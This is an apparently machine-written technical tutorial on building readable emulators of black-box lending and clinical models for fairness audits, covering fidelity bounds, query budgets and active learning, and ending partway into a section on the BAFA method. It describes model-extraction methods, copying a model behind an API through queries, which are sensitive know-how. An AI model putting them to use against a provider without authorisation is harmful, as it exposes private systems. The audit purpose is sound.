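# Building an interpretable emulator of a black-box API for regulatory audits

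## What an emulator is and when an audit needs one

An emulator is a simple, human-readable model that reproduces a complex AI system's answers closely enough that an auditor can examine it instead of the system. An auditor needs one when they cannot inspect the system itself. Many companies let outsiders use their models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer send an input to another and receive an answer. The company keeps the code, the training data and the model's internal workings private. Engineers call this black-box access. Commercial clinical prediction models, for example, often come with only an API, as Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*.

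An audit is an outside examination of whether a system meets a rule or standard. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) call the algorithm under study the "target" and the company that runs it the "platform".

### A lender's API

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on personal loans. Its API takes an application, with the applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The lender is the platform and its model is the target. A regulator suspects that the model approves applicants from group A more often than applicants from group B, and wants to know by how much. The regulator knows each applicant's group from its own records, so the application doesn't need to include it. Each application the regulator sends to the API is a query. The lender may charge for queries or cap them, so the regulator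 has a query budget, which is the number of queries it can send.

The quantity the regulator is after has a standard name, the demographic parity gap. In the form that Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give for a system with two possible answers, it is

gap = P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B),

where P(approve | group A) is the probability that the target approves an applicant from group A. The auditor estimates each probability by the approval rate in a sample, subtracts, and flags the platform if the size of the difference exceeds a tolerance fixed beforehand. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 52% of group B, the gap is 8 percentage points, and a tolerance of 5 points makes that a failure. Auditing research uses this measure as its stock example partly for a practical reason, which *Under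 manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) gives: it needs no record of the true outcomes. The regulator can compute it without knowing who would have repaid. The price is that the number leaves open why the gap exists.

The gap also depends on who is in the sample. It would probably be different for last year's applicants, all adults in the country, and applicants under 30. The audit population is the distribution of inputs, here applicants, that the regulator wants to draw a conclusion about. In this example, it is last year's applicants.

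The regulator can collect several thousand of the lender's answers and train a small decision tree on them, a chain of yes-or-no questions about income, debts and other factors that ends in "approve" or "refuse". The tree is an interpretable proxy, a model a person can read, trained to imitate the target. Its fidelity is the share of applicants in the audit population on whom the tree and the target give the same answer. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity this way on held-out test cases in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The disagreement rate is one minus fidelity. A tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the lender on 500 applicants in 10,000. Those 500 could all belong to group B, so the rate within each group matters as well as the overall rate. If the target returns a credit score instead of a decision, the residual is the proxy's score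 minus the target's score for one applicant, and fidelity is a stated measure of how small the residuals are.

A faithful proxy of a bad lending model makes the same bad decisions, so high fidelity does not show that the lender's decisions are good.

### From proxy to emulator

A proxy can help an auditor form ideas about a target and still be unfit to replace it. The news outlet The Markup audited Amazon's product recommendations using a model that mimicked them. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) replicated the audit and applied a standard method for ranking inputs by their influence. The method ranked brand and product reviews high in The Markup's model, but it gave a different ranking for a second mimic, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). An auditor who had built only one of the two would have had a plausible account of Amazon's system without knowing that the other model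 supported a different one.

Statisticians who imitate slow computer simulations use "emulator" to mean more than a proxy model. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) define an emulator as a proxy model together with a statement of uncertainty about how far the proxy is from the original. In *Known Boundary Emulation of Complex Computer Models*, Vernon, Jackson and Cumming (2018) consider emulation superior to interpolation and simple proxy modelling because it includes this statement.

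For the lender, the statement might be that, with 95% confidence, the approval gap computed from the tree on last year's applicants is within 2 percentage points of the target's gap. If the tree's gap is 8 points, the target's gap is between 6 and 10, and the regulator can conclude that it exceeds 5. If the bound were 4 points, the range would be 4 to 12, and the regulator could not draw that conclusion.

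The sentence must name a question, a population and a demonstrated bound on the error. The question matters because a tree that gets both groups' approval rates right may still put the income threshold in the wrong place, so an error bound for the approval rates does not cover the threshold. The population matters because, as Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference*, an emulator can be accurate on average over the whole range of inputs but poor in the small region that decides the result. Time also matters. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which deals with models that replace laboratory or computer experiments, treats permission to rely on such a model as a licence that an audit grants and that lapses when someone retrains the model or conditions drift.

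From here on, "proxy" means any readable imitation of the target, and "emulator" means a proxy shown to match the target closely enough to be examined in its place for a stated audit question and population. Statisticians use "emulator" slightly differently, for a model that gives a range of likely values at every input. A decision tree doesn't give such a range, so its error bound has to come from a separate test against new answers from the target.

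### Two origins

Research on emulators began in the 1980s with computer codes that were too slow to run often. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) proposed carefully choosing a limited number of runs and fitting a faster predictor to the results, with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. Such a predictor is an emulator, which *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) calls "a model of a model". *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) gives the example of a simulation that takes one second per run. Studying how its output responds to its inputs may require a million runs, or 11.5 days of computing. An emulator fitted to a few hundred runs can often match the accuracy that plain random sampling reaches with hundreds of thousands.

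O'Hagan also sets two conditions for a good emulator. At inputs where the simulation has already run, the emulator should return the known answer with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, its stated uncertainty should be realistic, which is tested mainly by running the simulation at new inputs and seeing whether the results fall where the emulator predicted. This test applies directly to audits, but other parts of the method fit less well. The usual scientific emulator assumes that the output changes smoothly with the inputs, whereas a loan decision switches from "refuse" to "approve" at a threshold. It is also built for speed and does not need to be readable. Finally, auditors, unlike climate scientists, have to consider that the system they are studying might behave differently because someone is checking it.

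Readable emulators came from machine learning, where researchers trained a transparent "student" model on the outputs of an opaque "teacher". An early example was Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. Because the network can label any example, TREPAN can request as many examples as needed to choose each question in the tree. With at most 15 questions per tree, the trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease and 95.9% for votes in the US Congress, but on only 85.7% for a task in DNA analysis. The procedure does not require the teacher to be a neural network. Two decades later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) proposed such trees as explanations of a whole model, which hold only as long as the tree approximates the model well.

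In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018, first circulated in 2017), Tan, Caruana and colleagues used student models to audit real risk scores. They assumed that the auditor cannot query the target and has only a file of past cases, each with the person's characteristics, the score and what later happened. They trained two transparent models on this file. Each is a sum of curves, one per characteristic, with curves for pairs of characteristics where needed. The first, the mimic model, predicts the score, and the second predicts the real outcome. The auditor can then subtract one model's curve from the other's for each characteristic and see where the score departs from what happened to people.

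They first tried the method on two scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for how likely a person stopped by New York police is to be carrying a weapon. The mimic model recovered the formula's three weights (3, 1 and 1) and gave zero weight to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score that used eight of sixteen recorded characteristics. The mimic model gave no importance to the eight unused ones, including race and sex. They then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The two models agreed on the effect of the number of prior offences over most of its range, but they disagreed on race. The mimic model rated African Americans as higher risk, and white defendants as lower risk, than the recorded outcomes supported.

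How far that finding can be trusted depends on the mimic model's fidelity, which was poor. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. A statistical test suggested that this was because COMPAS relied on characteristics missing from the file. In the terms used above, the COMPAS mimic was a proxy rather than an emulator, though it was useful for raising good questions.

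The same paper also examines Lending Club, an online lender that grades its loans. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This effect was much weaker in the mimic model of Lending Club's grades. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its scoring with some delay, but only Lending Club could confirm that guess.

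### Direct queries or an emulator

A regulator that wants only the gap does not need an emulator. It can draw applicants at random from the audit population, send them to the API and compare the two approval rates. With the rates above, 4,000 applicants from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within about 2 points either way. Using a proxy would add the proxy's own error. In the experiments in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which audited language models for differences in performance between groups, the difference computed from a proxy matched the target's only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, so the audit did not rely on the proxy for its estimate. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) covers methods for choosing queries well when they are scarce.

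Le Merrer and colleagues distinguish audits that check a precise rule against the target's answers from audits that build a local model of the target and investigate that model. They expect the second kind to carry less weight in court. It is still worth using because a regulator who has found a gap of 8 points usually has further questions, mostly about causes.

An emulator lets the regulator ask unlimited what-if questions. For example, the regulator can take every refused applicant from group B, raise their income by a tenth, change their postcode and count how many refusals become approvals. The regulator can also read the emulator itself. If the tree splits early on whether the applicant lives in certain postcodes, and group B is concentrated there, the regulator has a candidate explanation that comparing approval rates would not have revealed. Tan and colleagues think the main advantage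 of transparent models is that the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for.

An emulator also gives the regulator more privacy. The platform sees the queries used to train the emulator, but not the ones the regulator later runs on its own machine. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found. The protection begins only after training, so if a lender falsifies its answers during data collection, the emulator will copy the falsehoods.

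There is some tension between these benefits and the definition of an emulator. Nobody has shown an error bound for questions that nobody foresaw, and an applicant with an altered income and postcode may resemble no one in the audit population. The regulator can reuse the tree and the stored answers for a new question, but for that question the tree is again a proxy until a new test establishes an error bound. Liu and Yang's experiment suggests that the test is worth running. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 clinical models through queries alone. The readable formulas it wrote accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. In the same sessions it reported problems in the models, and of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a check on the models themselves. Most of these described something real but too small to pass the threshold, but 15%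 of all the checkable reports described something that was not found in the model at all. A regulator should likewise check what an emulator shows about postcodes with a few targeted queries to the lender's API before including it in a finding.

The regulator first sets the question, the population and the largest error it can accept. It then uses its query budget to collect answers, fits a readable model to them, and tests that model on held-out answers. It looks for falsified answers, partly with check queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source, and guards against the platform changing the target after the audit. Finally, it decides what the findings prove.

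## How accurate the emulator must be

The regulator wants the emulator's approval gap to be close to the target's, but it usually has only a fidelity figure. A short calculation shows that even 97% fidelity can leave the target's gap almost unknown if one of the groups is small.

### From disagreement to an error in the gap

Start with group A. The tree's approval rate differs from the lender's only because of applicants on whom they disagree. Each applicant whom the tree approves and the lender refuses pushes the tree's rate up, and each applicant in the opposite position pushes it down. Even if every disagreement pushes the same way, the rate cannot move by more than the share of group A on which the two disagree. Call that share D(A), and call the same share for group B D(B). The gap is one approval rate minus the other, so at worst the two errors add up:

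|emulator's gap − target's gap| ≤ D(A) + D(B).

Often the auditor knows only the overall disagreement rate, D. If group A makes up a share s(A) of the audit population and group B a share s(B), then

D = s(A) × D(A) + s(B) × D(B).

Let p be the smaller of the two shares. Putting p in place of both shares can only make the right-hand side smaller, so D is at least p × [D(A) + D(B)]. Dividing by p gives the bound:

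|emulator's gap − target's gap| ≤ D / p.

Yan and Zhang prove this in *Active Fairness Auditing* and use it to show that an audit can estimate the gap to within ε by learning a model that disagrees with the target at a rate of at most p × ε. *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses nearly the same steps to bound a "student" model's gap in terms of its teacher's.

Suppose the tree has 97% fidelity and group B is 10% of last year's applicants. The bound is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. For example, among 10,000 applicants, 1,000 are in group B, and the tree disagrees with the lender on 300. If all 300 are group B applicants whom the lender refused and the tree approved, group B's approval rate rises from the lender's 52% to 82% in the tree. The tree then appears to favour group B by 22 points, although the lender favours group A by 8.

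To keep the error within 2 points, the disagreement rate must be at most 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, which means 99.8% fidelity. None of the TREPAN trees described earlier, at 86% to 96%, comes near that. The requirement eases as the groups become more equal in size:

| Smaller group's share | Largest possible error in the gap at 97% fidelity | Fidelity that guarantees an error of at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|
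| 50% | 6 points | 99% |
| 30% | 10 points | 99.4% |
| 10% | 30 points | 99.8% |
| 5% | 60 points | 99.9% |

The worst case occurs when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction. A small tree could easily produce this case, because it has few questions and leaves out whatever affects few people. Suppose the lender refuses nearly everyone from a few postcodes where group B is concentrated, which is the kind of rule the audit is supposed to find. If the tree has no question about those postcodes, its errors will mostly be approvals of group B applicants whom the lender refused.

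A regulator that knows each applicant's group can get a much tighter bound than D / p by measuring disagreement separately in each group. If the disagreement rate is 3% in both groups, the first form of the bound gives 6 points instead of 30.

### When errors cancel

The bound gives a level of fidelity that is sufficient, but that level may not be necessary. Yan and Zhang themselves question whether an auditor who wants only the gap needs to learn the model, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) treats learning a copy and measuring the property on it as an inefficient baseline. An exact formula for the error shows why lower fidelity can be enough.

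Write "approve" as 1 and "refuse" as 0. The residual is then +1 when only the tree approves, −1 when only the lender approves, and 0 when they agree. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that

emulator's gap − target's gap = mean residual in group A − mean residual in group B.

The tree's answer for each applicant is the lender's answer plus the residual, so the tree's approval rate in a group is the lender's rate plus the group's mean residual. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's gives the tree's gap, which equals the lender's gap plus the difference in mean residuals. The formula also holds for scores and probabilities, where the gap is the difference between the groups' averages.

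Fidelity counts every disagreement against the tree. In the mean residual, a wrong approval and a wrong refusal in the same group cancel. Two invented trees show how far apart the two measures can be, again with 9,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B:

| | Lender | Coarse tree | Fine tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | – | 90% | 99.2% |
| Approved in group A | 5,400 (60%) | 5,400 (60%) | 5,400 (60%) |
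| Approved in group B | 520 (52%) | 520 (52%) | 600 (60%) |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points | 0 points |

The coarse tree disagrees with the lender on 1,000 applicants, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, half of the disagreements are wrong approvals and half are wrong refusals, so both mean residuals are zero and the tree reproduces the lender's gap exactly. The fine tree disagrees on only 80 applicants, all members of group B whom the lender refused and the tree approved. Group B's mean residual is 80 / 1,000, or 8 points, so the gap disappears from the tree's decisions. An auditor who chose between the trees by fidelity would choose the fine tree and find no gap.

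The coarse tree still gets one applicant in ten wrong, so it is unreliable for anything except the gap. The auditor also can't assume that errors will cancel, and has to measure the mean residual for each group by comparing the emulator's outputs with the target's.

### Fidelity differs between groups

By the definition in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021), the coarse tree preserves fairness and the fine tree does not. An imitation preserves fairness if a fairness measure computed from its answers is within a chosen ε of the same measure computed from the target's answers. In the paper's example of a failure, the target returns yes for one group when an input exceeds 6 and for the other group when it exceeds 5. A single cut-off cannot match both. With groups of equal size, an imitation optimised for fidelity puts its cut-off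 at about 5.5 and is wrong for both. When the group with the higher cut-off made up 27% of the population, LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one case at a time, placed the boundary close to 5. Everyone in the smaller group with a value between 5 and 6 then gets a yes from the imitation and a no from the target. These one-sided errors in the smaller group are the worst case of the bound, and they occur even though the target was not designed to deceive. The paper suggests that a shallow decision tree might avoid the problem because it can draw a more complicated boundary.

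Balagopalan and colleagues measured how common such differences are. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on four standard datasets (incomes, law students' bar results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending), then fitted simple imitations to them. None of the models used group membership as an input. Two of the imitations, a small decision tree and a sum of one-variable curves, covered the whole population, as an emulator would. The worst results came from the law school data, which has five racial groups. When the target was a neural network, the fidelity of the sum of curves was 13.5 points lower in its worst group than on average, and that of the tree was 11.5 points lower. On the other three datasets, neither of these imitations fell more than 1.5 points below its average in any group. LIME did worse, with a shortfall of up to 21.4 points.

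Their figures for mean residuals matter more for an audit of the gap. On the law school data, the tree's mean residuals differed by an average of 4.9 points between pairs of racial groups. By the identity above, this is the average error in the gap, and it is nearly as large as a 5-point tolerance. The same results include real examples of both invented trees. In the income data, one tree's fidelity differed by 3.4 points between men and women, but its mean residuals differed by only 0.5. In the reoffending data, another tree's fidelity differed by only 0.1 points between the two racial groups, yet its error in the gap was 1.2 points.

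Checking only the minority group would often have missed the group with the lowest fidelity, which was the majority group in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, target and whole-population imitation that Balagopalan and colleagues list.

Newer measurements also indicate that the effect is real and hard to predict. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compared a large model with a smaller one trained on its outputs, using the same income data. The gap between men and women barely changed, from 18.0 to 17.6 points, while the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates widened from 24.0 to 25.6 points. The second change is weak evidence because the comparison allowed groups as small as 20 people, and one changed answer in a group of 20 moves the rate by 5 points.

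*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi, 2024) found that training a student image classifier on a teacher's outputs significantly changed accuracy on up to 41% of the classes, even though such training often maintains overall performance. Under some training settings, the students were fairer than their teachers. That helps a company that wants to deploy the student, but it would mislead an auditor by making the teacher look fairer than it is.

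Fidelity can differ between groups partly because simple models approximate a complicated one badly where examples are sparse or the target's behaviour bends sharply. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, gives this as a reason why minority groups can get less faithful explanations even when the target is unbiased. *Faithful to What?* (2025) gives an example based on income, not a protected group. A linear imitation of a neural network trained on Californian housing data scored about 0.65 on the paper's fidelity measure in ordinary and high-income data, but only 0.289 at the low-income end, where the network's behaviour was far from linear. All these experiments used benchmark datasets, so their numbers don't carry over to a particular lender, but they show that an auditor can't assume the average fidelity holds for each group.

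### Three verdicts

Suppose the regulator has an emulator whose gap has size G and a demonstrated error bound e, and the legal tolerance is t. The target's gap then lies somewhere between G − e and G + e, which leads to one of three verdicts:

- In breach, if G − e is greater than t.
- Compliant, if G + e is at most t.
- Undecided, in every other case.

With a tolerance of 5 points and an error bound of 2, the lender is in breach if the emulator's gap is above 7 points and compliant if it is 3 or less. If the gap is in between, the result is inconclusive. If the error bound is larger than the tolerance, no result can show compliance. With the 30-point bound from the first example, the regulator could establish a breach only if the emulator's gap exceeded 35 points. Each verdict has the same confidence level as the error bound.

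The rule also gives the accuracy the emulator needs in a particular case. To confirm a suspected gap of 8 points against a tolerance of 5, the regulator needs an error bound below 3 points. Fidelity above 99.7% guarantees this if group B is 10% of applicants, and fidelity above 98.5% guarantees it if the groups are equal in size. For a suspected gap of 5.5 points, the bound must be below half a point, which requires fidelity above 99.95% when group B is 10% of applicants. Using an emulator to settle a case therefore makes less sense the closer the lender is to the legal limit.

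When the result is "undecided", it is better to narrow the range than to treat the result as compliant or as a breach. The regulator can first replace the overall disagreement rate with separate rates for each group, then estimate the mean residuals. If that isn't enough, it can estimate the gap directly from new queries to the target. Although the regulator has failed to show a breach, treating "undecided" as "compliant" would reward platforms for being hard to audit, since allowing few queries makes it harder to fit a good tree and to show that its error is small. Treating it as a breach would punish the lender for the regulator's poor tree.

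Some legal tests use a ratio instead of a difference. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which *Active Fairness Auditing* quotes, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The same three verdicts apply, but the auditor needs a range for each rate. Suppose the tree approves 60% of group A and 52% of group B, and disagrees with the target on 1% of group A and 3% of group B. The target's rates are then between 59% and 61% for group A and between 49% and 55% for group B. The lowest possible ratio is 49 / 61, or 80.3%, so the company would comply. If the disagreement in group B were 4%, the lowest ratio would be 48 / 61, or 78.7%, and the verdict would be undecided. A ratio can also be wrong when the tree's error is the same in both groups. If the target's rates were 60% and 52%, and the tree's were 10 points lower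 in each group, the difference would still be 8 points, but the ratio would be 84% instead of 87%.

### Where average fidelity is no help

A regulator shouldn't rely on its emulator to answer a refused applicant's complaint. Even at 99% fidelity, the emulator's output differs from the API's for about one applicant in 100, and the person complaining may be one of them.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) show in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that models can agree on most people and still give many individuals conflicting predictions. They copied neural networks by querying them, then made thousands of slight variants of each copy by randomly switching off some of its connections. One task was to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each of the mildest variants disagreed with the reference copy on at most about 10% of people, but between 20%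 and 74% of people, depending on the settings, got a conflicting answer from at least one of these variants. In a task that classified the sentiment of financial text, the copies agreed with the target more than 92% of the time, but the mildest variants gave conflicting answers for between 14% and 32% of texts. The demographic parity gap also varied among variants in two of the three census tasks.

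These percentages overstate the risk to any one person, because a conflict is counted even if only one variant out of thousands gives a different answer. Baltz and colleagues also studied neural networks, not readable trees. Still, many different models fit the same answers about equally well, and the auditor's tree is only one of them. The sound way to investigate one person's complaint is to send that person's application to the API itself.

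Rare harms are also hard to detect from overall fidelity. If the lender's software misreads a certain date format and refuses 10 good applicants in every 10,000, a tree that misses the fault completely loses only 0.1 points of fidelity. If the tree's disagreement rate D is 1%, only 10 of the 100 disagreements come from the fault. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, the error in its approval rate is at most D / s. Here that is 0.01 / 0.001, or 10, which is uninformative because no rate can be wrong by more than 1. To know this group's approval rate to within 2 points from overall fidelity alone, the auditor would need fidelity of 99.998%. An auditor who suspects a fault of this kind should search for it with queries designed to trigger it.

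Applicants near the cut-off are more numerous, and what-if questions, such as whether another £1,000 of income would have changed the decision, are of most interest for them. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how well simple models imitate a more complex one near the cut-off. He trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 places where it was almost evenly split between the two answers. Around each place he fitted a logistic regression to the network's answers at 3,000 nearby points and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, a typical error of about 23 percentage points, and 0.1094 close to the chosen place, a typical error of about 33 points.

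The overall figure conceals this because it is a weighted average:

overall error = sum over regions of (share of test points in the region × error in the region).

Only 4.3% of the test points fell in the region closest to the chosen place, so that region contributed 0.043 × 0.1094, or about 0.005, to the total of 0.0536. The average would hardly change if a simple model were perfect there or much worse than it was. Burger used artificial data and fitted each model to one neighbourhood, so we can infer little about loans from the size of these numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to any emulator. A regulator that wants to make claims about borderline applicants has to measure how much the emulator and the API disagree on those applicants.

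### Answers that vary, and answers in text

So far we have assumed that the target always gives the same answer to the same application. Many systems don't, especially language models, which choose their words partly at random. For such a system, the share of matching answers is a misleading measure of the emulator's accuracy. Suppose the target approves a certain applicant at random 60% of the time, and the emulator independently does the same. The emulator is perfect, but the two will agree in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of trials.

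What the auditor should compare is the probabilities of the answers. The standard measure is total variation distance. For one input, let P(y) be the probability that the target gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the emulator does. Then

TV = ½ × sum over all answers y of |P(y) − Q(y)|.

If the target approves an applicant with probability 60%, refuses with probability 30% and refers the case to a human with probability 10%, while the emulator's probabilities are 55%, 30% and 15%, the distance is ½ × (5 + 0 + 5) = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. The distance ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the two systems never give the same answer.

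The distance equals the largest difference in probability between the two systems on any yes-or-no question about the answer. If it is 5 percentage points, the probability of approval, of referral, or of "anything except refusal" differs by at most 5 percentage points. For any method of rating answers from 0 to 1, the average rating also differs by at most 0.05.

The earlier bounds still apply, using either the average distance over the applicants in each group in place of D(A) and D(B), or the average over all applicants divided by p. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, the distance on each input is 0 when the emulator agrees and 1 when it doesn't, so the average distance is the disagreement rate.

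Accuracy is harder to check when the API returns text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution over texts, given a prompt and settings such as how much randomness to allow. The auditor sees only one text per call, and the number of possible texts is enormous. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) cites the result that even testing whether two distributions over n-bit strings are identical takes a number of samples that grows like 2^(n/2). That is about a million samples for 40 bits, or five typed characters, and about a quadrillion for 100 bits.

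An auditor can avoid this by deciding in advance which features of the text matter. If the lender's system writes letters, the regulator might sort each letter into "approves", "refuses" or "asks for more documents" and train the tree to predict the probability of each category. With three categories, the distance is easy to estimate. The resulting bound covers only questions about these categories, such as whether group B gets more refusals. If the regulator later wants to know whether the letters to group B are ruder, it will need new categories and a new test.

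## Collecting the target's answers

A regulator can use its query budget to measure the approval gap or to learn the lender's whole model. The number of queries needed to measure the gap doesn't depend on how complicated the model is, but it rises steeply with the precision required. Learning the model can take far fewer queries than measuring the gap if the model is simple, and far more if it is complicated.

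### The cost of measuring the gap

Suppose the regulator queries n randomly chosen applicants from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other. If the true rates are a and b, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n].

Both terms are largest when the rates are 50%, so the margin in the worst case is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). Setting this equal to 0.02 gives n = 4,802, or about 4,800 queries per group and 9,600 in total. The lender's rates of 60% and 52% would need only slightly fewer, about 4,700 per group. Because n is under a square root, the number of queries needed for a margin of ε grows as 1/ε². Halving the margin to 1 point therefore takes four times as many queries, about 19,200 per group.

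A regulator that wants to prove a breach needs a slightly different calculation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, start from the gap that the auditor suspects and work out how many queries would probably confirm it:

total queries = [(1.96 + 0.84) × (σA + σB) / (suspected gap − tolerance)]².

Here σA is √[a(1 − a)], σB is √[b(1 − b)], and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a breach of the suspected size. With a tolerance of 5 points, the total is about 8,500 for a suspected gap of 8 points and more than 300,000 for a suspected gap of 5.5 points. The cases that are hardest to settle with an emulator also take a very large number of queries to settle without one.

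These figures assume stratified sampling, in which the regulator decides how many applicants to draw from each group. If it drew applicants at random from a population in which group B is 10%, it would need about 26,700 queries for a 2-point margin instead of 9,600, because most of them would go to group A. Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the queries in proportion to σA and σB (Neyman allocation), which needs fewer queries than an equal split when σA and σB differ. If the lender approved 95% of group A and 50% of group B, group A should get only 30% of the queries. The total for a 2-point margin would then be about 4,950, compared with 5,700 for an equal split. The regulator doesn't know the approval rates in advance, but it can estimate them roughly with a small pilot.

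### When learning the model takes fewer queries

Random and stratified sampling fix the queries before any answers arrive. Active selection uses the answers so far to choose the next query, which can require far fewer queries. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off between £0 and £100,000. The regulator first sends an applicant with an income of £50,000. If the lender refuses, the cut-off is higher, so the regulator tries £75,000, and continues testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so ten answers narrow it to about £100. Ten randomly chosen incomes would typically leave a range of about £18,000.

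With halving, the number of queries grows only as log(1/ε), and something similar holds for certain models with many inputs. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, study models that add up weighted inputs and answer according to whether the total is positive or negative. About d × log(1/ε) well-chosen queries are enough to learn such a model with d inputs to within a disagreement rate of ε. For ten inputs and the disagreement rate of 0.002 calculated earlier for a 2-point bound, the formula gives 10 × ln(500), or about 62, times an unspecified constant. Making the result ten times more precise would add 23 to the 62, whereas it would multiply the 9,600 direct queries by 100.

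The result relies on three assumptions, and a real lender is likely to break all of them:

- **The boundary passes through the origin.** If the inputs are centred there, neither answer is rare. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, shows that without this condition some targets need about 1/ε queries, even with only two inputs. If the lender refuses one applicant in 1,000, the regulator has to stumble on a refusal before it has any interval to halve.
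- **The inputs are log-concave.** Roughly, they form a single cloud that thins out quickly in every direction, as a bell curve does. Postcodes and job categories don't.
- **The answers contain no noise.** If the API gives the wrong answer with probability up to η, the number of queries needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², according to a lower bound in *Revisiting Perceptron* (2017). The factor is about 1.6 when η is 10%, and 25 when η is 40%.

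Lenders may also use decision trees, for which lower bounds of 1/ε queries are common. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warn against reading too much into such bounds, since active selection still helps in the limit of very high accuracy. That helps little when a regulator has only a few thousand queries. For budgeting, it is safer to treat d × log(1/ε) queries as the best case and 1/ε² as the number needed for an answer that assumes nothing about the model.

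### Querying where models disagree

A common form of active selection generalises the halving trick. Suppose the regulator has 10,000 applications on file and has already sent 300 of them to the API. One round then goes as follows:

1. The regulator fits several models that reproduce all 300 answers, for example three decision trees grown in different ways.
2. It runs the three trees on the remaining 9,700 applications. They all agree on 9,000 and differ on 700.
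3. It sends 50 of those 700 to the API.
4. Each answer contradicts at least one tree. The regulator discards or refits the trees that were wrong and starts again.

The version space is the set of all models that agree with the answers so far, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which any of them differ. The three trees are a small sample from the version space, which is usually too large to list. If the target is in the version space, a query outside the disagreement region is wasted, because every model in the version space already predicts the answer correctly.

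If the lender's model is more complicated than any tree the regulator considered, all the surviving trees may give the same wrong answer for some applicants. The method never queries those applicants, because the trees agree on them. Including some randomly chosen applications in every batch guards against this. The applications the method selects are mostly borderline cases, so the regulator can't estimate the population's approval rate by averaging the answers.

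An auditor who wants only the gap can stop querying well before learning the model. The rule in *Active Fairness Auditing* is to stop when the largest and smallest gaps among the models still consistent with the target's answers are at most 2ε apart. The midpoint of those two gaps is then within ε of the target's gap, even if the remaining models still disagree about many individual applicants. The rule also gives some protection if the platform later changes its model. Finding the best sequence of queries takes too much computation, so practical methods look for queries on which the remaining models disagree.

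A regulator can also make up applications rather than choose them from a file. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) points out that any algorithm that learns from queries it composes itself can copy a model behind an API with the same number of queries it normally needs for learning. But invented applicants can be implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the current job, and the target's answers about them may not matter to the audit. Real applications are useful even before the target has answered them. Some researchers have reported copying a neural network with about 1,000 queries, or a language classifier with about 2,000. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that such results mostly reflect related data that the researchers already had. A regulator without a file of realistic applications therefore shouldn't use those numbers to plan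 how many queries it will need.

### BAFA

*Audit Me If You Can* presents BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method for auditing language models that return scores. It measures whether the target ranks cases better for one group than for another. Ranking quality within a group is measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a toxic comment, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The audited gap is one group's AUC minus the other's. Unlike the approval gap, the AUC gap requires a record of the true answers.

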